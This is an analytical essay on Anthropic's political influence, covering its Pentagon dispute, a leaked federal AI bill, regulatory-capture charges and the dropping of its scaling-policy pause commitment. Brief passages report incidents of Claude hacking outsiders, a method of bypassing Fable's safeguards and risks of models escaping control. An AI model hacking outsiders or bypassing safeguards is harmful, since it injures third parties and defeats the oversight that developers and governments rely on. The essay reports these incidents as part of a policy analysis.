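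The judges in Washington gave the Pentagon more latitude. In April they weighed the financial harm to "a single private company" against interference with military decisions during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the label might be justified because AI is unpredictable and the government doesn't trust its supplier, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. The same two formed the majority in September, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes their finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. Their ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems, including those that contractors work on, but does not revive Trump's ban for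 the rest of the government.

Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The technology trade association CCIA also criticised the ruling for creating uncertainty for other suppliers (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). The full court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse expected it to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

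#### What commercial strength was good for

Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million, that would have been only about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue at the mid-2026 rate. A start-up with the Pentagon as its main customer might have had to give in. Anthropic's market share therefore protected its freedom to set limits on its own products, though the government still did not accept them.

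### Influence gained by holding back

Anthropic's refusal to sell Claude without restrictions was a form of restraint, and it won the company support well beyond the AI industry. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend. Clearinghouse lists 149 former judges, retired senior military officers, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, and employees of OpenAI and Google among those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the Washington case.

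The support from rivals' employees matters most for the race to the top, because developers compete for them. But it did not stop the Pentagon from getting the terms it wanted elsewhere. Publicity also made the dispute more damaging. Hegseth and Trump attacked Anthropic's public statements, and the California court thought it plausible that the government would have quietly made a deal after punishing the company in public. The day after the formal designation was signed, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei that "we are very close here."

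Restricting Mythos gave Anthropic more direct access to government. On 17 April, seven weeks after Trump's ban, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on the model. According to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. By June Anthropic had extended access to about 150 organisations, including NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

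Officials were interested in Mythos mainly because of what it could do, and would probably have wanted it even if Anthropic had put it on general sale. But restricting access gave Anthropic a say in who could use the model and for what. Giving up sales also made its warning more credible at a time when critics such as Altman were accusing the company of "fear-based marketing".

This influence depended on Anthropic's lead. If OpenAI had already been selling an equally capable hacking model, agencies could have gone to OpenAI instead. The access was also fragile, since export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models that summer. And the influence concerned cybersecurity, where the government already wanted help. Having Mythos did not persuade the White House to support a joint slowdown in June.

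### Which channels need a leading position

For most of these channels, a developer needs to be a serious competitor but not the leader.

| Channel | What it requires | Likely effect of slipping from first to a close second |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony and general advice | Expertise | None |
| Private briefings on new dangers | A model with new abilities | Some loss, because a rival may see the danger first |
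| Practices that become law | A frontier developer that follows them | Small |
| Lobbying and campaigns | Revenue or rich supporters | Small |
| Government dependence | A product that is hard to replace | Large if the lead was long, small if it was a few weeks |
| Public attention | Credibility | None, and a visible sacrifice may increase it |

Government dependence on a developer is the source of influence most closely tied to being first, but it did not get Anthropic what it wanted from the Pentagon. With leads as short as those of late 2026, Anthropic has little of this influence to lose. A six-week delay would probably have almost no effect on its influence in Sacramento or Washington, unless rivals used the time to pull far ahead.

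Anthropic would lose more influence by leaving the frontier. Within a year or so it would have little new to tell officials about the most dangerous models, and opponents of regulation could dismiss its safety practices as those of a company that no longer had to compete. It could still testify, publish research and pay for campaigns while its money lasted. Bengio and METR have influenced policy without any frontier model, but SB 53 also depended on companies that were already doing what it required.

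## Whether influence gained by competing is used for safety

Access to legislators makes AI safer only if a developer asks them for rules that reduce the danger. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic has long defended its place at the frontier partly by arguing that leading companies get a say in policy discussions in Washington. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

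Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, listed nine things Anthropic had done in the past year, including the draft, and asked what kind of company it was. Amodei replied with a list of nine sacrifices.

### Nine complaints and nine sacrifices

Calvin's first four complaints are about speed: Anthropic has a chip-design team, has made $500 billion in computing deals, spends heavily on AI research, and now has Claude "leading" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Two more are about Anthropic's rules. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise to slow down or stop on its own, and a new compliance framework set no binding limits on internal use.

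The last three concern the federal government. After the White House accord, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". It wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were evidence of a misconfigured test rather than misaligned goals. It also circulated the draft bill.

Mowshowitz reproduces the list and Amodei's reply. Amodei called the four items on speed ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, said the rule changes were needed for flexibility, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three items better. The first answer is weak because chips from a deal signed before September still arrive afterwards.

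The letter to Congress is the most troubling item for anyone who values Anthropic's influence. Officials listen to a developer partly because it knows things about its models that nobody else does, and that knowledge is much less useful to them if the developer plays down its own incidents. Anthropic later backed away from the letter.

Amodei's own examples are Anthropic's support for SB 53 and other state laws, its strict biological safeguards, the delay of Mythos, a policy essay, the refusal of the Pentagon's terms, support for export controls, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, detailed reports on its models, and a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He described these acts as both very costly to Anthropic and good for safety, and argued that they far outweigh Calvin's examples. But an expensive sacrifice can do little for safety, so each act needs to be checked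 for both its cost and its effect on safety.

Three tests help to judge such a list: whether the act required the company to give something up, whether it reduced risk, and whether a company interested only in profit would have done it anyway. Rivals' behaviour is the best evidence for the third test.

| Act | Costly? | Reduced risk? | Would a profit-seeking company have done it? |
|---|---|---|---|
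| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Yes, Anthropic feared losing billions | Little, because others supplied the Pentagon | No, eight companies reached agreements |
| Delaying Mythos | Yes, about two months of sales | Yes, if defenders fixed flaws in time | Possibly, to avoid lawsuits |
| Biological safeguards | Yes, they can block legitimate users | Probably | Partly, since OpenAI took similar precautions |
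| Supporting SB 53 | Little money, some political risk | Modestly | Probably not, as no other major developer had endorsed it |
| Refusing to sell to companies in China | Yes, lost sales | Little, if those companies used resellers | Partly, since buyers might distil the model |
| Supporting export controls | Little | Disputed | Quite possibly, since the controls hold back competitors |

Commercial advantage alone does not explain Anthropic's support for the controls in the last row, even though this looks like the clearest case of self-interest in the table. OpenAI would gain the same protection from Chinese competitors, and Mowshowitz reports that it is ceasing to support the controls. The policy essay cost almost nothing. The gift of stock does cost shareholders, but how much it helps safety depends on what the fund pays for.

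Of the actions in the table, refusing the Pentagon is the best evidence of sincerity, but it did among the least for safety. A sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity when a profit-seeking company would not make it, but in that case a profit-seeking rival will usually take the business, as OpenAI did within hours. Delaying Mythos did more good because nobody else was selling anything comparable for at least a few weeks.

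Laws avoid this problem because they bind a developer's rivals too. Lobbying is therefore how a developer's influence could most help or harm safety.

### The leaked draft bill

Anthropic's bill can be compared with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had already introduced in Congress on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the Act was the core of a 269-page discussion draft that had appeared seven weeks earlier. The comparison below follows Hashim and Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

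| Subject | Anthropic's draft | Compared with the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | They register with the Commerce Department, certify themselves and report any imminent risk within 72 hours | Weaker, with no licensing or standards |
| Stopping a dangerous model | The Commerce Department has to persuade a federal court | Much harder |
| State laws on frontier AI | Federal law replaces rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Similar, but states also lose the power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
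| Security, escaped models and automated AI research | Developers have duties in all three areas | Stronger |

Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

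Anthropic's draft would have displaced SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but not laws on child safety or civil rights. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reported that the company had urged Congress in June to leave state rules alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. The company changed its position only if its draft fell short of that standard.

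#### What critics objected to

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, warned that evaluators who needed no licence would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Calvin objected that the draft required courts to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model in use. Courts would also owe no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. Calvin concluded that getting a court to restrict a frontier model would probably be harder under the draft than under existing law.

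Hashim objected most to the draft's rigidity. Under it, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and states could not fill the gap, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Yet Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive the following year.

Mowshowitz was less harsh in comparing the draft with the FRONTIER Act, considering it stronger in some ways and weaker in others. But he didn't think it was clearly better than passing no law, given how much state law it would replace. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had raised a similar objection to the bill from which the FRONTIER Act came, calling it the best federal framework yet proposed but thinking that its sweeping effect on state laws made it harmful overall.

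#### How Anthropic explained it

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his statement. Cimino said that a few congressional offices had wanted to see what Anthropic's policy framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company wanted, such as the pacing proposals, which were too new to put into legal language.

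He defended replacing state rules in areas where a national standard would be stronger, and noted that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any law that did not limit regulation. But he promised to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. In SB 53, though, such thresholds define the risks that a developer has to plan for and report, and a threshold that is reasonable for planning may be far too high for deciding when a court can intervene.

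Cimino compared the power to block a model with the emergency powers courts already have over dangerous workplaces and chemicals. Mowshowitz replied that those dangers are ordinary, whereas a mistake with frontier AI could be impossible to undo. He would let the government block a model first and have the developer challenge the order quickly in court.

Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved from the start. In June the government had ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which in practice meant disabling both models for every customer. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific reason, but it believed the order concerned a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards that it had seen used only to find a few minor, already known flaws. A government that can do this without going to court can also use that power to punish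 a company it dislikes, and a California court had found in August that the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic was illegal retaliation.

But fear of abuse explains only part of the draft. It justifies making the government prove its case, but not letting evaluators certify themselves or telling a judge to weigh only one side's harms. It also barely explains why Anthropic, whose dispute was with the federal government, wanted to stop states from suspending models. Those provisions are easier to explain as protection for Anthropic's business, or as concessions to members of Congress who dislike regulation.

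#### What Amodei said he had read

In early December, Bullock wrote that Anthropic's leaders had always been good at saying sensible things about legislation, but that it was time to judge the company by its actions. Amodei answered in a long post. 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, described the post in detail.

Amodei wrote that in 2024 he had expected the governor to veto SB 1047 unless at least one big AI company was neutral. He therefore sketched several alternative designs for the bill, discussed them with its sponsor, wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and called the governor. Some critics accuse Anthropic of watering down the bill or even trying to kill it. Its defenders say that it weakened a strong bill that otherwise had no chance of becoming law. Amodei's account supports the defenders' view of Anthropic's motive,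 but the governor vetoed the bill despite the concessions.

He also said that after SB 53 passed, Anthropic pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, though this work attracted less attention. He believed Anthropic had played a key role in Illinois, whose law he called the strongest in the country. This is good evidence against the view that Anthropic wants only weak rules. It also makes the leaked draft harder to understand, because the draft would have displaced the Illinois law.

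Amodei explained that he had never read the text. He wrote that it was not a serious attempt to get a law passed, and that for a real bill he would have read every word twice, spent weeks in Washington and probably published the text. He accepted responsibility for presenting it as what looked like a complete bill and for making its effect on state law too broad.

If this is accurate, the draft is weak evidence of Amodei's own intentions. It is still evidence of how Anthropic uses its position, since most of a large company's influence is exercised by staff whose work the chief executive does not read. Congressional offices that receive a bill from a leading developer will also reasonably assume that the developer could accept it as law. Mowshowitz makes this point when he says that a draft anchors later bargaining.

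### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics from opposite camps accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture. Opponents of regulation say it wants strict rules to burden its competitors, while safety advocates said the leaked draft was too lenient towards Anthropic itself. Both could be right, because the ideal law for a selfish leading developer would require everyone to adopt its existing practices and make it very hard for anyone to stop its models.

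#### David Sacks and the "DMV for AI"

Sacks objects mainly to cost and delay. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported that in August 2026 he compared a regulator for AI with the DMV, the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval and that China would gain an advantage because it would not adopt the same limits. The suspicion of regulatory capture had also appeared in a leaked draft of a Trump executive order. The draft, quoted in *Here’s the draft Trump executive order on AI*, blamed state AI laws on "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy".

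Amodei had rejected Sacks's earlier criticism in a blog post. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025), he stressed how often Anthropic agreed with the administration on AI policy. A better answer is that SB 53's framework requirement does not apply to small developers, and a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement would restrict the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic, before it affected anyone trying to catch up. That makes these rules an unlikely choice for a company trying to use regulation to protect its lead.

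The leaked draft also contradicts this version of the charge. It would not have created anything like a DMV, because it required no licenses, even for evaluators, and the government would have had to go to court to stop a model.

Some rules would suit Anthropic better than its competitors, such as a requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. Anthropic could comply easily because it keeps its model weights on servers it controls, whereas a company that lets anyone download its weights cannot recall them. Some critics of Amodei's December post suspected that he wanted strict rules to suppress open-weight models. The requirement could be justified on safety grounds, since a dangerous model is worse if nobody can shut it down, but Anthropic's support for it would be weak evidence of sincerity.

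*Toward a Federal Framework*, a review by the think tank CSIS of legislation up to June 2026, found that modest state laws that mirrored industry practice had passed while the most demanding ones had failed. Industry capture would produce this pattern, but so would legislators preferring rules that companies had already shown to be workable.

#### Ben Thompson on the licence that sincerity gives

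Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026) that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively and even to defy the US government. His argument does not depend on anyone at Anthropic being insincere. He asks why a company that considered Mythos so dangerous would release Fable two months later and then resist when the government restricted it.

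He answers that Anthropic and OpenAI had together lost tens of billions of dollars building models that Chinese companies then distilled and offered cheaply. A developer in that position has to keep releasing better products and hold on to its customers. Anthropic's managers can do so with a clear conscience, he argues, because they believe the world is safer if Anthropic succeeds. This fits Zarkesh's description of colleagues who had an altruistic reason to keep Anthropic ahead.

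Anthropic's defenders can point out that Fable was not the model the company had withheld, since Fable passes questions about hacking to a weaker model. Thompson himself thinks the cautious release of Mythos may have been justified. Defenders can also cite cases in which the company's beliefs and business interests diverged, such as its refusal of the Pentagon's terms. But Thompson expects both conflict with the government and commercial aggression from Anthropic, so it is hard to think of a decision by the company that would prove him wrong.

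His argument is more useful as a warning than as an accusation. If sincere people can persuade themselves that whatever helps Anthropic also helps safety, their sincerity does not guarantee that they will use the company's influence well. They would need to accept checks by people who do not share that belief.

#### Dave Karpf on who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, also accepts that Amodei means what he says. But *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that the head of a leading company should not design the rules for its industry. Karpf thinks that every one of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic and that Amodei will revise them if they get in the company's way. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

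Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluator. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because banks must admit them by law or face heavy fines. Evaluators inside Anthropic would depend on the company's goodwill. Evaluators who earned a fifth of what their Anthropic colleagues earned would soon apply for jobs there, and if they earned as much, the money would come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf compares them with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

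Amodei can reply that he is asking for more than self-regulation. In November, he included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, and Karpf says the banking system worked because of a legal requirement. But the draft that Amodei's company had circulated a few weeks earlier let developers pay evaluators who certified themselves. Such a law would not have removed the conflict of interest that Karpf described in September.

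Karpf's broader claim is less convincing. Rules that match Anthropic's existing practices do burden it less than its competitors, but this is true of any company that takes a precaution before the law requires it. If that were a reason to reject a rule, no company could support making its own precautions compulsory. Karpf's alternative is for the government to use its existing powers, for example by having the Federal Trade Commission hold AI companies liable for harm. Cimino said that Anthropic's draft preserved liability under state common law, so it would not have prevented all of this.

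Karpf's argument about who should write the text is stronger. The FRONTIER Act shows that Congress could produce a serious bill without starting from a leading company's draft. Legislators can ask Anthropic what is technically possible and still decide for themselves how to license evaluators and when to stop a model.

### How to tell sincere advocacy from self-serving advocacy

An act is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that a sincere company is more likely to do it than a selfish one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer initially thinks Anthropic is equally likely to be sincere or selfish. If a sincere company had an 80% chance of endorsing SB 53 and a selfish one 40%, the endorsement would double the odds of sincerity, raising its probability from 50% to 67%. If a sincere company had a 20% chance of circulating something like the leaked draft and a selfish one 60%,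 the draft would then divide the odds by three, lowering the probability from 67% to 40%.

Someone who accepts Amodei's explanation of the draft would give it less extreme numbers and end up above 50%. Real companies also have mixed motives, and their employees disagree. Still, the calculation shows why long lists of good and bad deeds settle so little. Evidence that both kinds of company would produce, such as the detailed reports that the law increasingly requires, should hardly change anyone's mind.

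Private lobbying is better evidence of how a company uses its influence than public essays are, because the company has less reason to put on a show when it doesn't expect the public to see. Anthropic could provide much better evidence by publishing every bill and amendment it sends to legislators. Critics would no longer have to rely on leaks, and the company would get credit for the work in state capitals that Amodei says few people notice.

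Support for a rule that burdens Anthropic more than its competitors would also be evidence that it uses its influence for safety. One example is a rule that the government license and assign evaluators, because Anthropic could no longer choose who inspects it. Support that continued after Anthropic fell behind would be further evidence. A company that is ahead may want everyone to slow down so that it can keep its lead, but that motive couldn't explain Anthropic's support if it were six months behind Google and still asked for the same speed limit, even though the limit would make catching up harder.

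Anthropic's motives matter mainly because they help predict how it will use its influence when nobody is watching. A company can support a good law for selfish reasons, and SB 53 protects whistleblowers regardless of why Anthropic endorsed it. Anthropic's record is better in the states, where it helped pass laws, than in Congress, where its most detailed known proposal would have replaced some of those laws with weaker powers to stop a model.

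Amodei has said that he will personally lobby for strong rules in the states and in Washington over the coming months. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, so he may find this difficult. The rewritten draft will show which objections the company accepted. Cimino has already promised to change the wording on state law. Licensed evaluators, standards that the Commerce Department can tighten, and a court that weighs the danger of leaving a model in use would all reduce Anthropic's control over its own products. Including them would therefore be much stronger evidence that the company uses its influence for safety.

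## Why promises to hold back are hard to keep

A developer can promise to stop once its models become too dangerous, but it has to decide again when that moment comes. By then it has more customers, investors and contracts than when it made the promise. In Anthropic's early years, for example, many people understood it to have promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities, but it now advances it regularly. In 2023 it committed in writing to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, and in February 2026 it withdrew that commitment.

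### Whether Anthropic promised not to push the frontier

Anthropic said in its early public statements that it wanted to avoid speeding up the race. One of its leaders said the company shouldn't race ahead, build far bigger models than other developers or stir up excitement about the latest advances. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company must make "every effort" to keep its safety research from accelerating the deployment of dangerous technology. But it adds that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on models far behind the frontier. Neither statement is a promise never to release the best model available.

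Some people understood Anthropic to have made a firmer commitment in private. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, talked to Amodei and came away believing that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The pseudonymous writer Gwern discussed this with Amodei in October 2022 and understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research, but release only second-best ones until another company moved first. A critic of Anthropic reports that Nishad Singh, another early investor, had the same impression. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Ruben Bloom, who works on the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees gave him the same assurance in 2022 to justify working there.

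Other accounts are weaker. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* reported an employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front of the pack but not at the front. That is an aim, which a company can change without breaking its word. An employee who joined in 2023 says it was always clear that such remarks were general thoughts about strategy. Anthropic also told potential investors in 2023 that the developers of the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up", which is an unlikely pitch from a company that planned never to lead.

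The first two generations of Claude fit Gwern's understanding. Claude 2 could read longer texts than its competitors but was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as an advance on the frontier. Some observers thought the advance was too small to be "meaningful". That argument no longer matters much, because Anthropic clearly took the lead for a time with Fable 5 in 2026.

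Nobody has produced a written promise, and *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* accepts that there was no hard public commitment. Amodei may have described a strategy that his listeners took for a promise, or he may have made a promise and later changed his mind. Several people formed the same impression in separate conversations, so they are unlikely to have all misheard. Anthropic also did little to correct them. Mowshowitz argues that the company should have known people were making major decisions, including whether to support it, based on that impression.

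### The 2023 commitment to pause

A written policy should have prevented such misunderstandings. Anthropic (2023) published its first Responsible Scaling Policy that September. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2 was at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but could not yet contribute much to a catastrophe. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for a model's level.

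Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. It designed the tests to give a warning while a model still needed about six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. A model that narrowly passed one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be below that level. If a test gave a warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training. If a model had already reached the dangerous level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

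Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it said that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one too. The main exception was an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments and explain itself publicly as far as possible. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

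The board could change the policy, and it did so repeatedly.

| Version | Main changes that affect pausing or outside scrutiny |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones; extended the testing interval from three months to six |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one |
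| 2.2, May 2025 | Stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Removed the commitment to pause |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Made explicit that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks fit |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Let Anthropic's independent trust request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
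| 3.4, July 2026 | Redefined the threshold for automated AI research; limited fully unredacted risk reports to a group of at least 200 employees |

Some of these changes had good reasons. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in its log of updates that it had once finished its tests three days late, and concluded that a three-month interval made testers rush. It also added thresholds, including one for AI that speeds up AI research. But Anthropic made the exception for insiders in the same month that it first had to meet the ASL-3 standard.

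The October 2024 change mattered most because it made the promise depend on rivals. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if a less careful company reached a threshold first, reasoning that its own model would then add little risk. In return, it would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. Anthropic still had to stop if it was the first to reach a threshold. As late as version 2.2, it called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

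### What replaced it

Version 3.0 removed that wording. Anthropic said it did this because, if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) added that the highest safeguards in the old policy might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. RAND, a research institute, had found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

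Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to pass them easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Instead, it separated its own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards and now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering important internal models as well as public ones. The old policy required Anthropic to stop if its safeguards were inadequate. Now it can usually continue if it decides that the benefits justify the risk and publishes its reasons, though it still promises to delay in some cases, depending on its rivals' position.

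Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much such a policy depends on judgement. On 10 February 2026 the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace a junior researcher, but admitted that this ability was getting harder to rule out and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one. Crossing the lower threshold would not by itself have forced a pause. Anthropic would have had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, and it published a report on that risk anyway.

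Anthropic has since redefined the higher threshold twice. In version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also considers it crossed if AI progress as a whole doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. For example, if better methods and more computing power normally multiply effective compute by 9 in a year, doubling the rate of progress would multiply it by 81 in the same time. If AI made research much faster but other obstacles kept overall progress at its old pace, that would not be enough.

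The pace of Epoch AI's index recently doubled, but this doesn't settle whether progress has doubled in Anthropic's sense. The doubling covers only five months, and Anthropic compares current progress with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much. Still, Anthropic may soon have to decide whether it has crossed a threshold that it set itself and has already changed.

### Karnofsky's case against binding promises

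Karnofsky began pushing for the new policy in February 2025 and doesn't consider it a reluctant retreat. He says he never meant such policies to bring about a voluntary pause. He wanted them to make companies work harder on safeguards and to give governments practices to copy.

Karnofsky thinks the old policy did this well when its goals were achievable. It made Claude much harder to trick into helping with chemical or biological weapons. Researchers had to develop better classifiers, engineers had to build them into every product, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked. Partner companies that sell Claude had to run the classifiers too. He believes that so many busy people cooperated because everyone knew the company's leaders had publicly declared the goal.

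The higher levels had the opposite effect, removing the urgency that had produced the ASL-3 safeguards. Staff generally understood these levels to require protection against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such defences in time without halting development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. The teams could either try projects that were unlikely to succeed or make gradual improvements and hope that the deadline never came.

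An unattainable target also put pressure on how Anthropic judged its own models. If it declared that a model had crossed the line, it would have to stop. Karnofsky thought stopping would badly damage the company and do the public little good, since rivals would continue and few people would believe the warning. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards would be ready. He doesn't think Anthropic ever made an unreasonable call, but he wanted to remove that pressure.

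A rigid promise can also lead a company to work on the wrong things. To meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic worked hard to limit how quickly data could leave its systems, to make it harder to copy out a model's weights. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many duller improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. He prefers ambitious but achievable goals, just as a runner may go faster by aiming for a personal record than for the world record.

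Karnofsky's most persuasive argument is that these promises distort judgement, because a company that has to penalise itself for finding danger has a reason not to find it. But Anthropic could have kept the penalty and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky thought outside review was too untested to rely on in early 2026, when Anthropic had tried it on only one of the four kinds of risk it assesses. That objection is weaker now that Anthropic lets outside evaluators work inside the company.

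His success story is also ambiguous, because Anthropic built those classifiers while its policy barred it from releasing an ASL-3 model without strong safeguards. He thinks the prospect of public embarrassment was the main motive, and that it will also push Anthropic to meet the roadmap's goals. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of them by launching some ambitious research projects on security and finishing an internal report on how long it should keep data. Those goals were easy, so meeting them is weak evidence that the company would meet one requiring sacrifice without the threat of having to stop.

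### Whether later promises are worth anything

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who assessed the new policy for GovAI, disliked it at first and then warmed to it. They thought Anthropic had three options once it could no longer expect to meet its own requirements. It could pause and fall behind, though they had never thought a pause likely. It could keep the promise and use the exception for reckless rivals, which would give it a reason to claim that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise openly and explain why, which they preferred.

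Williams and Freund still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a well-known promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, whereas few people will react to a risk report that admits a high risk and justifies the release. Other companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's may also weaken their own without publishing anything comparable in return. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic could have made more promises that it could have kept, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a rule that the board must approve the release of very capable models.

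Mowshowitz also prefers an open retreat to a secret one, but he calls it a broken promise and thinks Anthropic should lose trust for it. The policy always allowed for changes, but employees had described it as a much stronger commitment. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses before he heard the Sirens. When a critic complained in 2023 that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called such criticism lazy. He has since said he meant only that the conditions were clear, not that they would never change.

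Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, thinks critics have taken that reply out of context but accepts much of the complaint. Thomas supports the new policy but admits that many employees, Thomas included, made the commitments of 2023 and 2024 sound far more binding than they were. Thomas also accepts that the policy played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety. Anthropic therefore got part of what it wanted from the promise before keeping it required any sacrifice.

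Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, says AI companies break every safety promise that requires a major sacrifice as soon as they have to make that sacrifice. Habryka thinks Anthropic's old policy was unworkable and the company was right to abandon it, but that people should hold the company to account for having made the promise.

Yudkowsky's rule is too strong to fit Anthropic's record. The company put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and still maintains them, at what it calls a reasonable cost, but it abandoned the promise that could have stopped it from training new models. Outsiders therefore have reason to believe a developer's promises when they require little sacrifice and to discount them heavily when they require a lot. Unfortunately, a pause is among the promises that require the most.

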